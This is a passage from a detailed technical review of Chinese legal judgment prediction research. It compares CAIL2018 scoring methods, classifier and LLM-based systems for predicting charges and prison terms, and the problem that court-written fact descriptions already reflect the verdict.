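The formula uses a logarithm so that the score depends on the ratio between the terms, because a six-month error is serious for a one-year sentence and minor for a ten-year one. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined for a term of zero. A prediction with d up to 0.2 earns full marks, and the mark then falls by 0.2 for each further 0.2 of distance, reaching zero when d is above 1. The final score is the average mark over all cases, shown in the results table on a scale of 0 to 100.

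The overview doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, which the "log" function gives in most programming languages, the marks for Hu's 12 months and for a ten-year sentence are as follows:

| Mark | Predictions for a real term of 12 months | Predictions for a real term of 120 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10–14 | 99–146 |
| 0.8 | 8–9 or 15–18 | 81–98 or 147–179 |
| 0.6 | 7 or 19–22 | 66–80 or 180–219 |
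| 0.4 | 5–6 or 23–27 | 54–65 or 220–268 |
| 0.2 | 4 or 28–34 | 44–53 or 269–327 |
| 0 | 0–3 or 35 and over | 0–43 or 328 and over |

For someone sentenced to ten years, a prediction of 12 years and two months gets full marks, and a prediction of four years still gets partial credit. With base-10 logarithms, the range for full marks would be wider, from six years and four months to 15 years and ten months.

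The scoring also doesn't account for the limits set by law. If the real term is 36 months, any prediction from 30 to 44 months earns full marks, even though in an injury case a 44-month term is above the basic range and rules out probation.

HFL's winning 77.70 is an average, and very different sets of predictions can produce it. A model could score about that by giving nearly every defendant a term one step away from full marks, or by being right for 78% of defendants and badly wrong for the rest. The second kind of model would be much more dangerous to rely on. The formula also doesn't cover life imprisonment or the death penalty.

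### Intervals instead of months

Most later research sorts prison terms into intervals instead of using this score, and counts a prediction as right only if it falls in the same interval as the real term. *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced TopJudge, divided the terms into 11 intervals, and many other papers followed it. Liao and colleagues mention 11 classes in one part of their paper and 10 intervals in another.

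Intervals suit classifiers because each interval can serve as a category. Most teams in the 2018 challenge treated prison terms as a classification problem because simple linear regression (fitting a formula that outputs a number) did worse. Zhong and colleagues warn that the choice of intervals greatly affects the results.

Some choices of classes make the task very easy. The prompt in *RAG+* (2025), a work on supplying LLMs with reference texts, offers three answers: up to 36 months, more than 36 and up to 120, and more than 120. For Hu, any prediction of up to three years would count as correct. *The Judge Variable* (2025) criticises a prediction study by Peng that also used three classes, the lowest covering everything from acquittal to less than four months in prison. That class held 57% of the cases, so a model that always chose it would be right 57% of the time without distinguishing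 acquittals from convictions. *The Judge Variable* suggests predicting guilt first, then the length of the sentence only for those found guilty.

Another way of scoring comes from *LawBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for LLMs. It uses the same distance d without the steps, as *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains in detail. For each case, the score is 1 − d / log 216, and the base of the logarithm makes no difference because it cancels out. The table compares the three methods on the same predictions:

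| Real term | Predicted term | 2018 challenge | Three intervals | LawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 37 months | 1.0 | Wrong | 0.995 |
| 36 months | 12 months | 0 | Right | 0.805 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 0.4 | Right | 0.878 |
| 120 months | 48 months | 0.2 | Right | 0.832 |

Because the interval method checks only whether the predicted and actual sentences fall in the same interval, it can count a one-month error as wrong and a two-year error as correct. Almost all predictions score high under LawBench's method, so 0.8 is a poor score. LawBench's method also excludes cases in which the court imposed life imprisonment or the death penalty.

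LawBench's scoring program extracts the prison term from an LLM's written answer and can get it wrong. According to *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, the program takes the first duration in months, and looks for years only if it finds no months. Read literally, this rule would turn "one year and two months" into two months. If the program finds no duration, the answer scores zero, so guessing a term never scores worse than giving none.

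Papers can use the same name for different measures. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) also reports a "normalized log distance", but it takes the logarithm of the difference in months. On that measure, an error of 12 months counts the same for a one-year sentence as for a ten-year one, and zero is the best result instead of the worst.

Scores also depend on the version of the dataset. In the results compiled in *The Judge Variable*, one 2019 model predicted the sentence with 41.4% accuracy on a version of CAIL2018 with about 101,000 cases and 60.4% on one with about 1.6 million. These figures can't be compared with HFL's 77.70 either, because that score gives partial credit for near misses.

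### Costs, confidence and disagreement between judges

All of these scores penalize errors in opposite directions equally or almost equally. If the court gave Hu 12 months, predictions of 18 and 8 months both score 0.8, although a judge who followed the first would keep Hu in prison six months too long. Mistaking a theft for a robbery lowers a model's score as much as the reverse error, but only the first mistake exposes the defendant to a minimum sentence of three years.

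Researchers can choose scores that take this into account. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025), a study of AI models that predict bail decisions, treats denying bail to someone who deserves it as worse than granting it to a criminal. One of its measures is the share of a model's bail denials that are correct. Suppose 100 people should get bail and 100 should not. Model A wrongly denies bail to 20 of the first group and rightly denies it to 70 of the second. Model B denies it to 30 of the first group and 80 of the second. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but 78% of A's denials are correct, compared with 73% of B's.

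CAIL2018 has almost no acquittals, so other data is needed to measure how often a model would label an innocent person guilty, which is the most important comparison of this kind. An average over all cases can also hide higher error rates for some groups of defendants.

The scores also don't measure confidence. The challenge scored only a classifier's final answer, so a near tie between theft and robbery counted the same as a clear case. A judge would want to know which predictions are uncertain. Liao and colleagues partly address this by also reporting how often the right answer was among their model's top two. For charges, the model's first choice matched the court's in 82.40% of cases, and one of its top two did in 90.64%. A judge shown both would see the right charge more often, but would still have to choose between them.

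Finally, it is hard to know what a good score would be, because judges disagree. Cui and colleagues write that there is a clear gap between machine and human performance, but they give no human score with that claim. No study seems to have had several Chinese judges independently sentence the same CAIL2018 cases. *The Judge Variable* criticises the usual practice of ignoring which judge decides a case, and the CAIL2018 records don't name the judge.

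The missing figure, how much two judges' sentences would typically differ in the same case, could change how the 2018 results look. If a second judge typically gave 16 months where the first gave 12, the second would score 80 on the challenge's scale, and the best model's score, HFL's 77.70, would be close to a human's. If the second judge typically gave 13 months, that judge would score 100, and the best model would be well below human level.

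## How models get from case facts to a charge and a sentence

Researchers have made their models much more elaborate since 2018. A case that Liao and colleagues use to illustrate VERDICT, their team of LLMs, can show what each addition does. In January 2025, a man surnamed Zhang was drinking at a public barbecue stall when a stranger, Li, looked at him. Zhang felt provoked and beat Li with a beer bottle, which threw the stall into chaos. A forensic examination found a minor injury. Zhang said he was only venting his anger and had no personal grudge against Li.

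The injury suggests a charge of intentional injury under Article 234, as in Hu's case. The court instead convicted Zhang of picking quarrels and provoking trouble, a public-order offence under Article 293, which normally allows up to five years in prison instead of three. Liao and colleagues report only three systems' answers for this case, so we can only guess what the older models would have predicted.

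### Adding up words

The simplest classifiers add up points for words. The support vector machine in the first CAIL2018 experiments computes a score for every charge:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is the frequency of one word in the fact description, reduced if the word is common in all cases. Each w is a weight that the program learns for that word and that charge, and b is a constant. Suppose "minor injury" adds 2.0 points to intentional injury and 0.8 to picking quarrels, while "venting anger" adds 0.1 and 0.9. Intentional injury then scores higher, 2.1 to 1.7. Because the score is a sum, "venting anger" adds the same number of points wherever the assault took place, so the formula can't give the motive more weight when the assault was in a public place.

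Neural networks can combine facts in this way. A CNN detects short phrases. BERT, a network that Google researchers released in 2018, learns from large amounts of general text before it trains on court cases, and it interprets each word using the whole passage. In their usual form, though, both networks predict answers from the text in one step, and nothing ensures that the three answers are consistent.

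### Predicting in a judge's order

According to *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021), a judge always decides the law articles first, then the charge that follows from them, and finally the prison term. TopJudge, from 2018, builds this order into the network. If f is the fact description, a model that treats the questions separately computes:

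article = A(f), charge = C(f), term = T(f)

TopJudge computes:

article = A(f), charge = C(f, article), term = T(f, article, charge)

A, C and T are parts of one network. A passes on a set of internal numbers rather than a final choice, so a near tie between Articles 234 and 293 can still affect C's prediction. This design discourages impossible combinations, such as Article 234 with a charge of theft, but it can also carry an error from one part to the next. If A wrongly gives strong weight to Article 234 in Zhang's case, C will probably predict intentional injury, and T will predict a term that fits that charge. The three answers would be consistent with each other but based on the wrong article.

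In Liao and colleagues' comparison on a small version of CAIL2018, TopJudge predicts the correct law article in 78.60% of cases, against 69.52% for a plain CNN. Its lead is 7.6 points on charges and 2.5 on prison terms. Using earlier predictions to make later ones can't explain the whole improvement, because the gain is largest on articles, which TopJudge predicts first. Training one network on all three tasks may have helped, or the two models may differ in other ways.

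*Legal Judgment Prediction via Multi-Perspective Bi-Feedback Network* (2019) also used the predicted charge and term to correct the predicted article. In the same comparison, its network is less accurate than TopJudge on articles and charges but about half a point better on terms. The order in which judges are assumed to decide the article, charge and term is also idealised, because after a guilty plea the term usually comes from the prosecutor's recommendation.

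### Theft or robbery, injury or disorder

Descriptions of thefts and robberies use mostly the same words, except for those about the force or threats in a robbery. LADAN, a neural network that Xu and colleagues published in 2020, separates such similar crimes by grouping law articles with similar wording and removing what the articles in each group have in common. It then uses the remaining features, which distinguish the articles, to find the relevant words in the facts. For theft and robbery, it should give extra weight to words such as "knife" or "threatened".

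Zhang's case is harder for LADAN because Articles 234 and 293 are in different chapters of the Criminal Law and share little wording, so it might not group them together. Courts confuse or distinguish crimes for reasons that may not appear in the statutes' wording.

Feng and colleagues (2022) instead labelled legal events by hand in a set of cases and trained a model, EPM, to find the main event and its details. In Zhang's case, the event is an assault, with Zhang as the attacker, Li as the victim, a beer bottle as the weapon and a minor injury as the result. EPM also applies constraints that keep the article, charge and term consistent. Irrelevant details should affect such a model less, but it depends on which details people chose to label. If the labels don't cover motive or a public setting, the model loses the facts that separate Article 293 from Article 234.

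NeurJudge (2021) uses its own first predictions to separate the circumstances that establish the crime from those that affect the sentence. The blow with the bottle would go in the first group, and a confession or compensation in the second. This comes closer to how a judge uses the facts, because a detail can be irrelevant to the charge but important for the sentence.

The table shows the accuracy Liao and colleagues report for these models. Their version of CAIL2018 has 134,739 cases, 99 law articles and 115 charges, and they sort prison terms into intervals.

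| Model | Main idea | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Short phrases | 69.52% | 73.56% | 33.24% |
| BERT | Pretraining on general text | 76.54% | 75.85% | 29.80% |
| TopJudge | Judge's order | 78.60% | 81.17% | 35.70% |
| LADAN | Differences between similar articles | 78.70% | 80.86% | 36.14% |
| NeurJudge | Separate circumstances | 78.74% | 79.04% | 37.44% |
| EPM | Events and constraints | 83.98% | 79.10% | 36.69% |
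| VERDICT | Team of LLMs | 85.35% | 82.40% | 39.76% |

In this comparison, none of the three models published between TopJudge and VERDICT predicts charges better than TopJudge. The survey *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024) reports that LADAN improved on earlier methods in all three tasks, but its advantage over TopJudge is negligible here.

Some of the figures may also be second-hand. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different selection of 82,138 cases, but reports the same term accuracies as Liao and colleagues for TopJudge (35.70%) and LADAN (36.14%). Its macro-F1 for TopJudge is 17.63, far below Liao and colleagues' 31.49. Two independent tests are unlikely to match exactly on one measure and differ so much on the other, so at least one group probably copied the accuracies from earlier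 work.

### Models that have already studied legal documents

BERT learned from general text, but Cui and colleagues counted 12 models by 2022 that had instead learned from legal documents before any training on a specific task. One of them was Lawformer, a Chinese model from the team that also built CAIL-Long. It can process long documents because it compares most words only with their neighbours and connects a few selected positions to the whole text. It could, for example, connect a motive on the first page of a judgment with an injury report on the third.

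CAIL2018 is a poor test of Lawformer's ability to handle long documents. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested Lawformer and BERT on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases with an average length of about 440, probably in characters, and most cases of that size fit into BERT. Lawformer predicted the right charge in 73.3% of the cases and BERT in 76.4%. They also used a second dataset, CMDL, whose cases have several defendants and are nearly three times as long. There, Lawformer did better than BERT on prison terms (23.4% against 20.8%) but still worse on charges and articles.

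Yang and colleagues also found that BERT predicts charges better than TopJudge (71.8%) and NeurJudge (71.2%), whereas Liao and colleagues found it worse than both. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues drew cases evenly across charges, so a rare crime counts as much as theft. These conflicting results make it doubtful that the specialized designs of 2018 to 2022 were generally better than a well-trained BERT.

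### Prompting, searching and fine-tuning

An LLM can answer from the facts alone, after searching for legal texts, or after further training on past cases. Yang and colleagues compared all of these using Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The figures are accuracies on the same 1,000 cases:

| System | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on cases | 80.6% | 76.4% | 19.2% |
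| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 60.9% | 56.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 62.9% | 58.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 79.9% | 76.6% | 20.0% |
| LegalEvolver | 82.1% | 79.4% | 22.1% |
| Qwen-Max, a much larger model, prompt only | 78.8% | 76.4% | 10.5% |

Search alone barely helps, because the model often searches for the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues give the example of a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A model that initially predicts fraud may search for "elements of the crime of fraud" and find a correct definition that doesn't settle the case. The crime is fraud if the victim meant to hand over the property, and theft if the victim only meant to let the defendant use it for a moment. A better query would include the borrowed phone, the escape, and the distinction between theft and fraud.

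LegalEvolver trains the model to write such queries. The researchers let the model attempt the same case several times and compare attempts that reached the court's result with attempts that didn't. Another LLM turns the differences between the queries into scoring criteria, for example that a query should mention the decisive facts. The researchers then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and shifts the model towards whatever scores well. As the model improves, they derive new criteria from its latest attempts. The model can search law articles, earlier cases, 7,214 clauses of judicial interpretations and 64 sections of sentencing guidelines.

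Most of the improvement over the plain LLM comes from the earlier and simpler step of fine-tuning, or further training on examples with known answers, which raised charge accuracy by almost 20 points. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, added 1.6 points, and the special criteria for queries added another 1.2. With 1,000 test cases, a difference of 1.2 points is 12 cases, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.3 points, so the test is too small to show whether the last step is a real improvement.

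Another way to use an LLM is to retrieve similar cases and let the model reason from them. In PLJP, published in 2023, smaller specialised models suggest possible answers and find precedents, and an LLM then chooses among the answers. For Zhang, PLJP retrieved precedents under both Article 234 and Article 293. According to Liao and colleagues, it got the charge wrong because it followed the Article 234 cases, whose descriptions of a minor injury resembled the one in his case more closely. A plain LLM made the same mistake.

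Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained small LLMs to write out four steps: the facts, the law article, the charge and the sentence. A larger LLM, given the result of each case, first wrote example reasoning, and the small models learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, complete reasoning and consistency between the steps. The researchers trained on judgments from 2024 to 2026 and tested on 30,000 CAIL2018 cases. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, macro-F1 on charges rose from 0.539 without training to 0.842 after fine-tuning and 0.897 after reinforcement learning.

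Kang and colleagues score a predicted prison term as exp(−3 × |predicted − real| / real). For a real term of 12 months, a prediction of 14 months scores 0.61 and one of 18 months scores 0.22. The same model's average rose from 0.194 to 0.521. Part of this improvement may come from a reward that favours typical sentences. They fit a bell curve to the past prison terms for each charge and give the model more credit the closer its prediction is to the peak. When they removed all the consistency rewards, including this one, from a smaller Qwen model, its sentence score fell from 0.505 to 0.453. Predicting a typical sentence is a sensible way to raise an average score, but it works against defendants with unusual cases.

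### VERDICT, a team of LLMs

VERDICT, which Liao and colleagues presented in March 2026, divides the work among five LLM agents named after court staff. For Zhang's case, it works as follows:

1. The "court clerk" lists the key facts, including intent, actions, consequences and severity. Its instructions forbid it to suggest an article or a charge.
2. The "judicial assistant" searches a library of statutes and picks about five candidate articles.
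3. The "case-handling judge" chooses one article and explains the choice. For Zhang, it drafts Article 234 because of the injury.
4. The "adjudication supervisor" checks the draft against the statutes and a memory of earlier cases. It rejects Article 234 because the attack took place in public and Zhang was venting anger, and asks for a new draft. The system allows at most three rounds.
5. The "presiding judge" combines the results and gives the final article, charge and prison term in months. For Zhang, it chooses Article 293, as the court did.

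The memory contains earlier cases and short rules that Liao and colleagues call micro-directives. An LLM writes a rule by summarising a group of cases with the same result, then compares pairs of cases to make the rule's conditions more precise. The system raises its confidence in a rule when checks confirm it, lowers it when they don't, and deletes rules whose confidence falls too low. The rule that decided Zhang's case was roughly "public place plus venting anger means Article 293".

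The program scores each memory's relevance as 0.4 × the overlap in law articles + 0.3 × the links to similar cases + 0.3 × the similarity of the text. The overlap is the number of articles that appear in both the memory and the candidate list, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, a memory labelled only with Article 293 has an overlap of 1/5 with a list of five candidates that includes it. Measuring this overlap lets the program find a useful precedent even when the weapon and the setting are different.

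The case-handling judge is the only agent with special legal training. It is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on correct answers and then on pairs of wrong and corrected ones. The other agents use DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model.

On CAIL2018, VERDICT has a macro-F1 of 83.29 for law articles and 82.36 for charges. For prison terms, Liao and colleagues report 34.08 in their main results and 29.08 in a later table for what should be the same system. Both tables give an accuracy of 39.76%, so one of the macro-F1 scores is probably a typo. VERDICT's accuracy is 1.2 to 1.5 points above the best older method on each task, a small lead for a system that needs at least five LLM calls per case.

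Liao and colleagues also tested it on CJO2025, a set of 8,199 judgments from after 1 January 2025. The LLMs' training data can't include these cases, but it may include the judgments in CAIL2018.

| System | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 71.30% | 72.19% | 36.83% |
| NeurJudge | 73.69% | 74.30% | 42.87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with statutes | 83.01% | 81.44% | 35.38% |
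| PLJP | 86.30% | 83.20% | 44.25% |
| VERDICT | 90.56% | 85.84% | 45.68% |

On new cases, TopJudge and NeurJudge score 5 to 9 points lower on articles and charges than they do on CAIL2018, while VERDICT scores higher. This is good evidence that LLM systems perform better on new cases than the older classifiers do. These cases include only articles and charges that also occur in CAIL2018, so they don't test the models on crimes that are new to them.

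The researchers then tested VERDICT with parts removed. On CAIL2018, charge accuracy fell from 82.40% to 81.70% without the fine-tuned judge, to 79.80% without the division into agents and to 79.13% without the memory. It fell to 67.95% with the small untrained Qwen model in every role, so much of VERDICT's strength may come from using a large model such as DeepSeek-V3 for most roles. The memory stores a case only if the final answer matches the court's, and Liao and colleagues don't make clear whether it kept growing during the tests. If it did, VERDICT received feedback on earlier test cases that the other methods never had.

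### General LLMs in 2026

Some general LLMs now predict charges well without training on CAIL2018 or using a legal search tool. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases between February and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest macro-F1 on charges at 0.84, followed by Qwen3.6-Max (0.82), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.81), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.78) and GPT-5.4 (0.68). Of two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.74 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.30. Companies have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate how well the best current LLMs can do.

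Gemini's 0.837 is almost the same as the team nevermore's 0.836 in the 2018 challenge, but the two results can't be compared directly. Nevermore's model was trained on labelled cases and had the list of charges, while the LLMs were given only a prompt. The challenge also tested models on newly published judgments, whereas CAIL2018 had been public for eight years by 2026, so an LLM's training data might have included the test cases and their results.

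A set of 4,000 cases with more than 200 charges and the usual imbalance would have only about four cases for each charge outside the top ten. Lu and colleagues ran each model once per case, so chance could easily shift the macro-F1. An LLM may also name the right crime in words that don't match the label, a problem that a classifier choosing from a list doesn't have.

The other results from 2026 show how much depends on the test:

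| Source | System | Test cases | Charge macro-F1 | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B with JPO | 30,000 | 0.897 | 0.521 on their own scale |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,000 | 0.837 | Not tested |
| Liao and colleagues | VERDICT | Part of a set of 134,739 | 0.824 | 39.76% accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | LegalEvolver | 1,000, balanced across charges | 0.719 | 22.1% accuracy |

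These results do not show that a small Qwen model beats Gemini. A fair comparison would test all four systems on the same cases, preferably using judgments published after the systems were trained.

### Why prison terms remain the hardest part

Every method in these tables does far worse on prison terms than on charges. *RLJP* (2025), which gives LLMs explicit logical rules, improved on earlier systems in all three tasks but gained least on prison terms. *RLJP* suggests that sentencing factors are more complex and that judges' subjective views play a larger part.

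Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a fraud case from Hunan province. In September 2021, a man surnamed Deng falsely claimed to own a large quantity of timber and got a buyer to pay a 50,000 yuan deposit. Deng confessed after his arrest, repaid the money and obtained the buyer's forgiveness. The court sentenced him to three years.

Fraud is easy to predict as the charge, but the sentence depends on a threshold that the Criminal Law doesn't set. Article 266 allows up to three years in prison for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. Hunan's rules treat 50,000 yuan as huge, so the sentencing range for a fraud of that size there starts at three years.

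The guidelines then allow a reduction of up to 40% for compensation and forgiveness, which would cut a hypothetical baseline of 42 months to about 25. But a confession allows only a "lighter" punishment, so the sentence can't go below 36 months. BERT and PLJP both predicted one to two years. PLJP found the right law article but used the lower sentencing range because it didn't retrieve the local threshold.

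Chen and colleagues built MSR², a system that can look up such details. Its model, Qwen3-8B, can search statutes, about 1,200 law books, 10.7 million criminal judgments and 200 provincial and municipal sentencing guidelines. The model first lists the factors that affect the sentence, such as the amount involved, a previous conviction, a confession or the victim's forgiveness. It then searches for any information it lacks and gives an exact term, which the researchers convert into one of ten intervals. In Deng's case, it found the fraud article, the Hunan threshold and the rule on forgiveness, and predicted a sentence of three years.

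Its training combines two rewards. The first makes up 80% of the total and depends on whether the predicted term falls in the right interval. The other 20% depends on the list of factors, which another LLM rates for accuracy and support in the facts. Training on results alone would also reward a model that reaches the right term for bad reasons, and the second reward addresses this weakness.

The table gives results for CAIL2018 and for CJO22, a separate set of 1,698 longer cases that the researchers used only for testing.

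| Method | CAIL2018 accuracy | CAIL2018 macro-F1 | CJO22 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word frequencies | 42.05% | 26.66 | 33.16% |
| BERT | 42.34% | 22.64 | 33.57% |
| NeurJudge | 36.84% | 18.51 | 26.80% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 11.38% | 8.72 | 15.14% |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | 20.57% | 16.73 | 22.67% |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 28.16% | 18.70 | 29.03% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 41.84% | 22.31 | 37.63% |
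| Qwen3-235B, answer only | 38.05% | 26.82 | 37.28% |
| MSR² | 46.18% | 28.84 | 44.29% |

MSR² scores highest in both tests, but on CAIL2018 it beats a word-counting program by only about four points. That program can't look up a threshold or calculate a reduction, so its 42% must come from the typical penalties in cases with similar wording. The lead grows to 11 points on CJO22, where the cases are longer and the classifiers weren't trained on cases from the same set. Looking up the rules seems to help most when a model can't rely on familiar patterns.

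Chen and colleagues also made the task easier than it is in court. They removed cases with several charges or several law articles, as well as death sentences, life sentences and cases without a prison term. Even so, MSR² chose the wrong interval for more than half of the defendants. The collection of 10.7 million judgments could contain some of the test cases, along with the sentences given, though the researchers say they inspected every source to prevent this.

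Judges decide some of what remains. Whether a theft counts as pickpocketing can depend on whether the place was public and whether the victim was carrying the item. Judges also have to decide how genuine a defendant's remorse is and how much weight to give a confession. To test their LLM rater, Chen and colleagues asked three legal experts to score, from 1 to 10, the lists of sentencing factors for 200 cases. The experts' scores correlated at only 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The experts rated lists rather than passing sentences, but if they differ this much on which factors the facts support, judges probably also differ on the length of the sentence.

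## Why the input text already reflects the verdict

The systems described so far, from word counting to VERDICT and LegalEvolver, all work from the fact description. The court writes this text after it has heard both sides and knows the result. By then the judge has decided which witnesses to believe and has little reason to record details that made no difference. The input therefore already reflects the judge's answers to the questions that usually decide contested cases.

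### One fight, three accounts

In an invented case, two men called Sun and Ma quarrel over a parking space, and Ma loses two teeth. The same event could read like this in three documents:

- **Ma's complaint to the police:** "Sun has hated me for years. He came at me for no reason and kept hitting me until my teeth fell out."
- **Sun's defence statement:** "Ma grabbed my collar and swung at me first. I pushed him away, and he hit his mouth on the car door."
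- **The judgment:** "During a quarrel over a parking space, the defendant Sun punched the victim Ma in the face, knocking out two teeth. An expert appraisal found a minor injury."

Ma and Sun disagree about who started the fight and whether Sun hit Ma at all. The court settles the second question by writing that Sun "punched" Ma, and doesn't mention the first. If Sun's account were true, he might have acted in justifiable defence and committed no crime, but the court's two sentences don't show that he raised this. The court also omits the old grudge because it didn't affect the charge. The remaining text is close to a restatement of Article 234, with an injury grade that points to the sentencing range of up to three years.

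If the judge had believed Sun, the fact description would have begun with Ma grabbing his collar, so the verdict affects the wording of the input. This doesn't mean that judges distort the facts. They have to explain the result, and listing every rejected claim would make the judgment hard to follow. The effect is probably small when the defendant admits everything, because the three accounts would then be similar. It should be largest in contested cases, where a defendant would most want to know the likely outcome.

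### Words that give the result away

Sometimes the court describes the facts in words that nearly name the crime. In the fact section of a sample judgment in *JuDGE* (2025), a benchmark for programs that draft Chinese judgments, the court writes that the defendant "defrauded" the victim of 81,000 yuan by offering to arrange medical care. A neutral account would say that the victim paid for help and never received it. The court had to decide whether this was fraud or a broken promise, and the word "defrauded" already reflects its decision.

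Some fact descriptions repeat the prosecution's account. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) prints the prompt it used for CAIL2018, including a sample case about a man surnamed Guo who drove after drinking. The facts open with the procuratorate's accusation. They end by calling the evidence reliable and sufficient and asking the court to punish him, which may push models towards guilty verdicts. Two crosses replace the name of the crime, the most obvious clue to the verdict, but the rest of the wording remains.

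Lu and colleagues addressed this problem when they built a dataset of Chinese prosecutors' decisions. Some documents stated that the evidence was lawfully collected and sufficient, which would let a model rule out a decision to drop the case for lack of evidence. The researchers had an LLM flag such passages, and two legal experts reviewed them and removed those that revealed the decision. According to COHUBICOL, the organisers of CAIL2018 don't say whether or how they cleaned the data.

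*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model is helped by wording that gives away the outcome. It used decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The model was given a few words describing each claim and a short summary of the facts, and had to predict whether the claim won, lost or ended in some other way. An LLM wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome, but at least one of two expert annotators still found wording that gave it away in 26% of the 1,128 test claims.

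The researchers' best simple model used 5,000 three-word phrases. They had an LLM pick out the phrases that could reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it chose 200, or 4%. They then compared versions of the model with and without these phrases:

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
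| Trained again without the 200 | 61.6 |
| Legal experts with the same texts | About 51 |

Predictions based on the 200 phrases alone were better than those of the experts, who were law PhD students specialising in employment law. But removing the phrases before training lowered performance by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments are still usable as training data if researchers check them for text that gives away the outcome.

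The small loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the LLM may have missed many phrases that reveal the verdict. On a sample of 30 phrases, it agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time. Deleting phrases also can't restore facts the court left out. Even with every revealing phrase removed, the judgment against Sun would still not mention that Ma had a hand on his collar.

### Classifying and forecasting

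COHUBICOL objects mainly that CAIL2018 contains nothing from which to forecast an undecided case. The facts come from the judgment and may be an incomplete or partial account of what happened. A real forecast would need material from before the decision, such as a lower court's ruling. The missing dates are another obstacle. COHUBICOL also warns that the word "prediction" may lead lawyers and policymakers to think forecasting is more advanced than it is.

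The review also objects that the source documents already contain the law articles, charge and prison term, so it is unclear what a lawyer gains from predicting them. This is a good objection to using the model on those same cases, but not to the labels, which every classifier needs for training. The input is the problem, because it comes from the same document as the answer. If the organisers had paired Hu's 12-month sentence with the police file instead, the label would be the same, but the test would measure forecasting.

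Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that researchers often call prediction. Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by result using the rest of their text. Outcome forecasting means estimating a result from material written before the decision. The search patterns that extracted "intentional injury" from Hu's judgment performed outcome identification, and models trained on CAIL2018 perform outcome-based categorisation. Watson and colleagues report that Medvedeva and McBride argued in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023) that relatively few studies predict future judgments.

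The last round of the 2018 challenge and the CJO2025 test of VERDICT both used judgments published after the training data. The input was still the court's own account of the facts, so the models were categorising cases rather than forecasting verdicts.

The European Court of Human Rights makes a direct comparison possible. For some applications, it publishes a summary of the facts and its questions to the government, often years before it decides. In 2021 Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained the same models once on these early documents and once on the facts in the final judgments, using the same cases. The models had to say whether the court found a violation. This is the accuracy on 540 cases decided in 2019:

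| Model | Facts from the judgment | Early document |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 79% | 67% |
| H-BERT, a version of BERT for long texts | 92% | 65% |
| LEGAL-BERT, pretrained on legal texts | 90% | 61% |

A model that always answered "violation" would have been right in 58% of these cases. H-BERT was 13 points better than the support vector machine on the judgments but two points worse on the early documents. Model rankings on CAIL2018 may therefore not hold for undecided cases either.

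Besides hindsight, the drop could also come from missing information, because the early document mostly gives the applicant's side. The early document's shorter length doesn't explain the drop, since the support vector machine did about as well when the researchers shortened the judgment facts to match. The gap appeared for every test year from 2016 to 2019. In 2020 the scores on judgment facts fell to about the level of the early documents, and the researchers found no explanation.

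### Starting from the evidence

The closest Chinese experiment, *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024), uses 657 first-instance civil cases of ten types, including unpaid wages, leases and inheritance. Each case includes the plaintiff's claims, the evidence from both sides, the facts the court found, and whether the court fully supported, partly supported or rejected each claim. The cases contain 1,630 claims in total.

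They had LLMs predict the results in three ways. In the first, the model got only the claims and the evidence. In the second, it first wrote its own version of the facts from the evidence and then used this as additional input. In the third, it got the claims and the court's facts. The table gives the accuracy for four general models:

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's facts |
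|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| Average | 46.7% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

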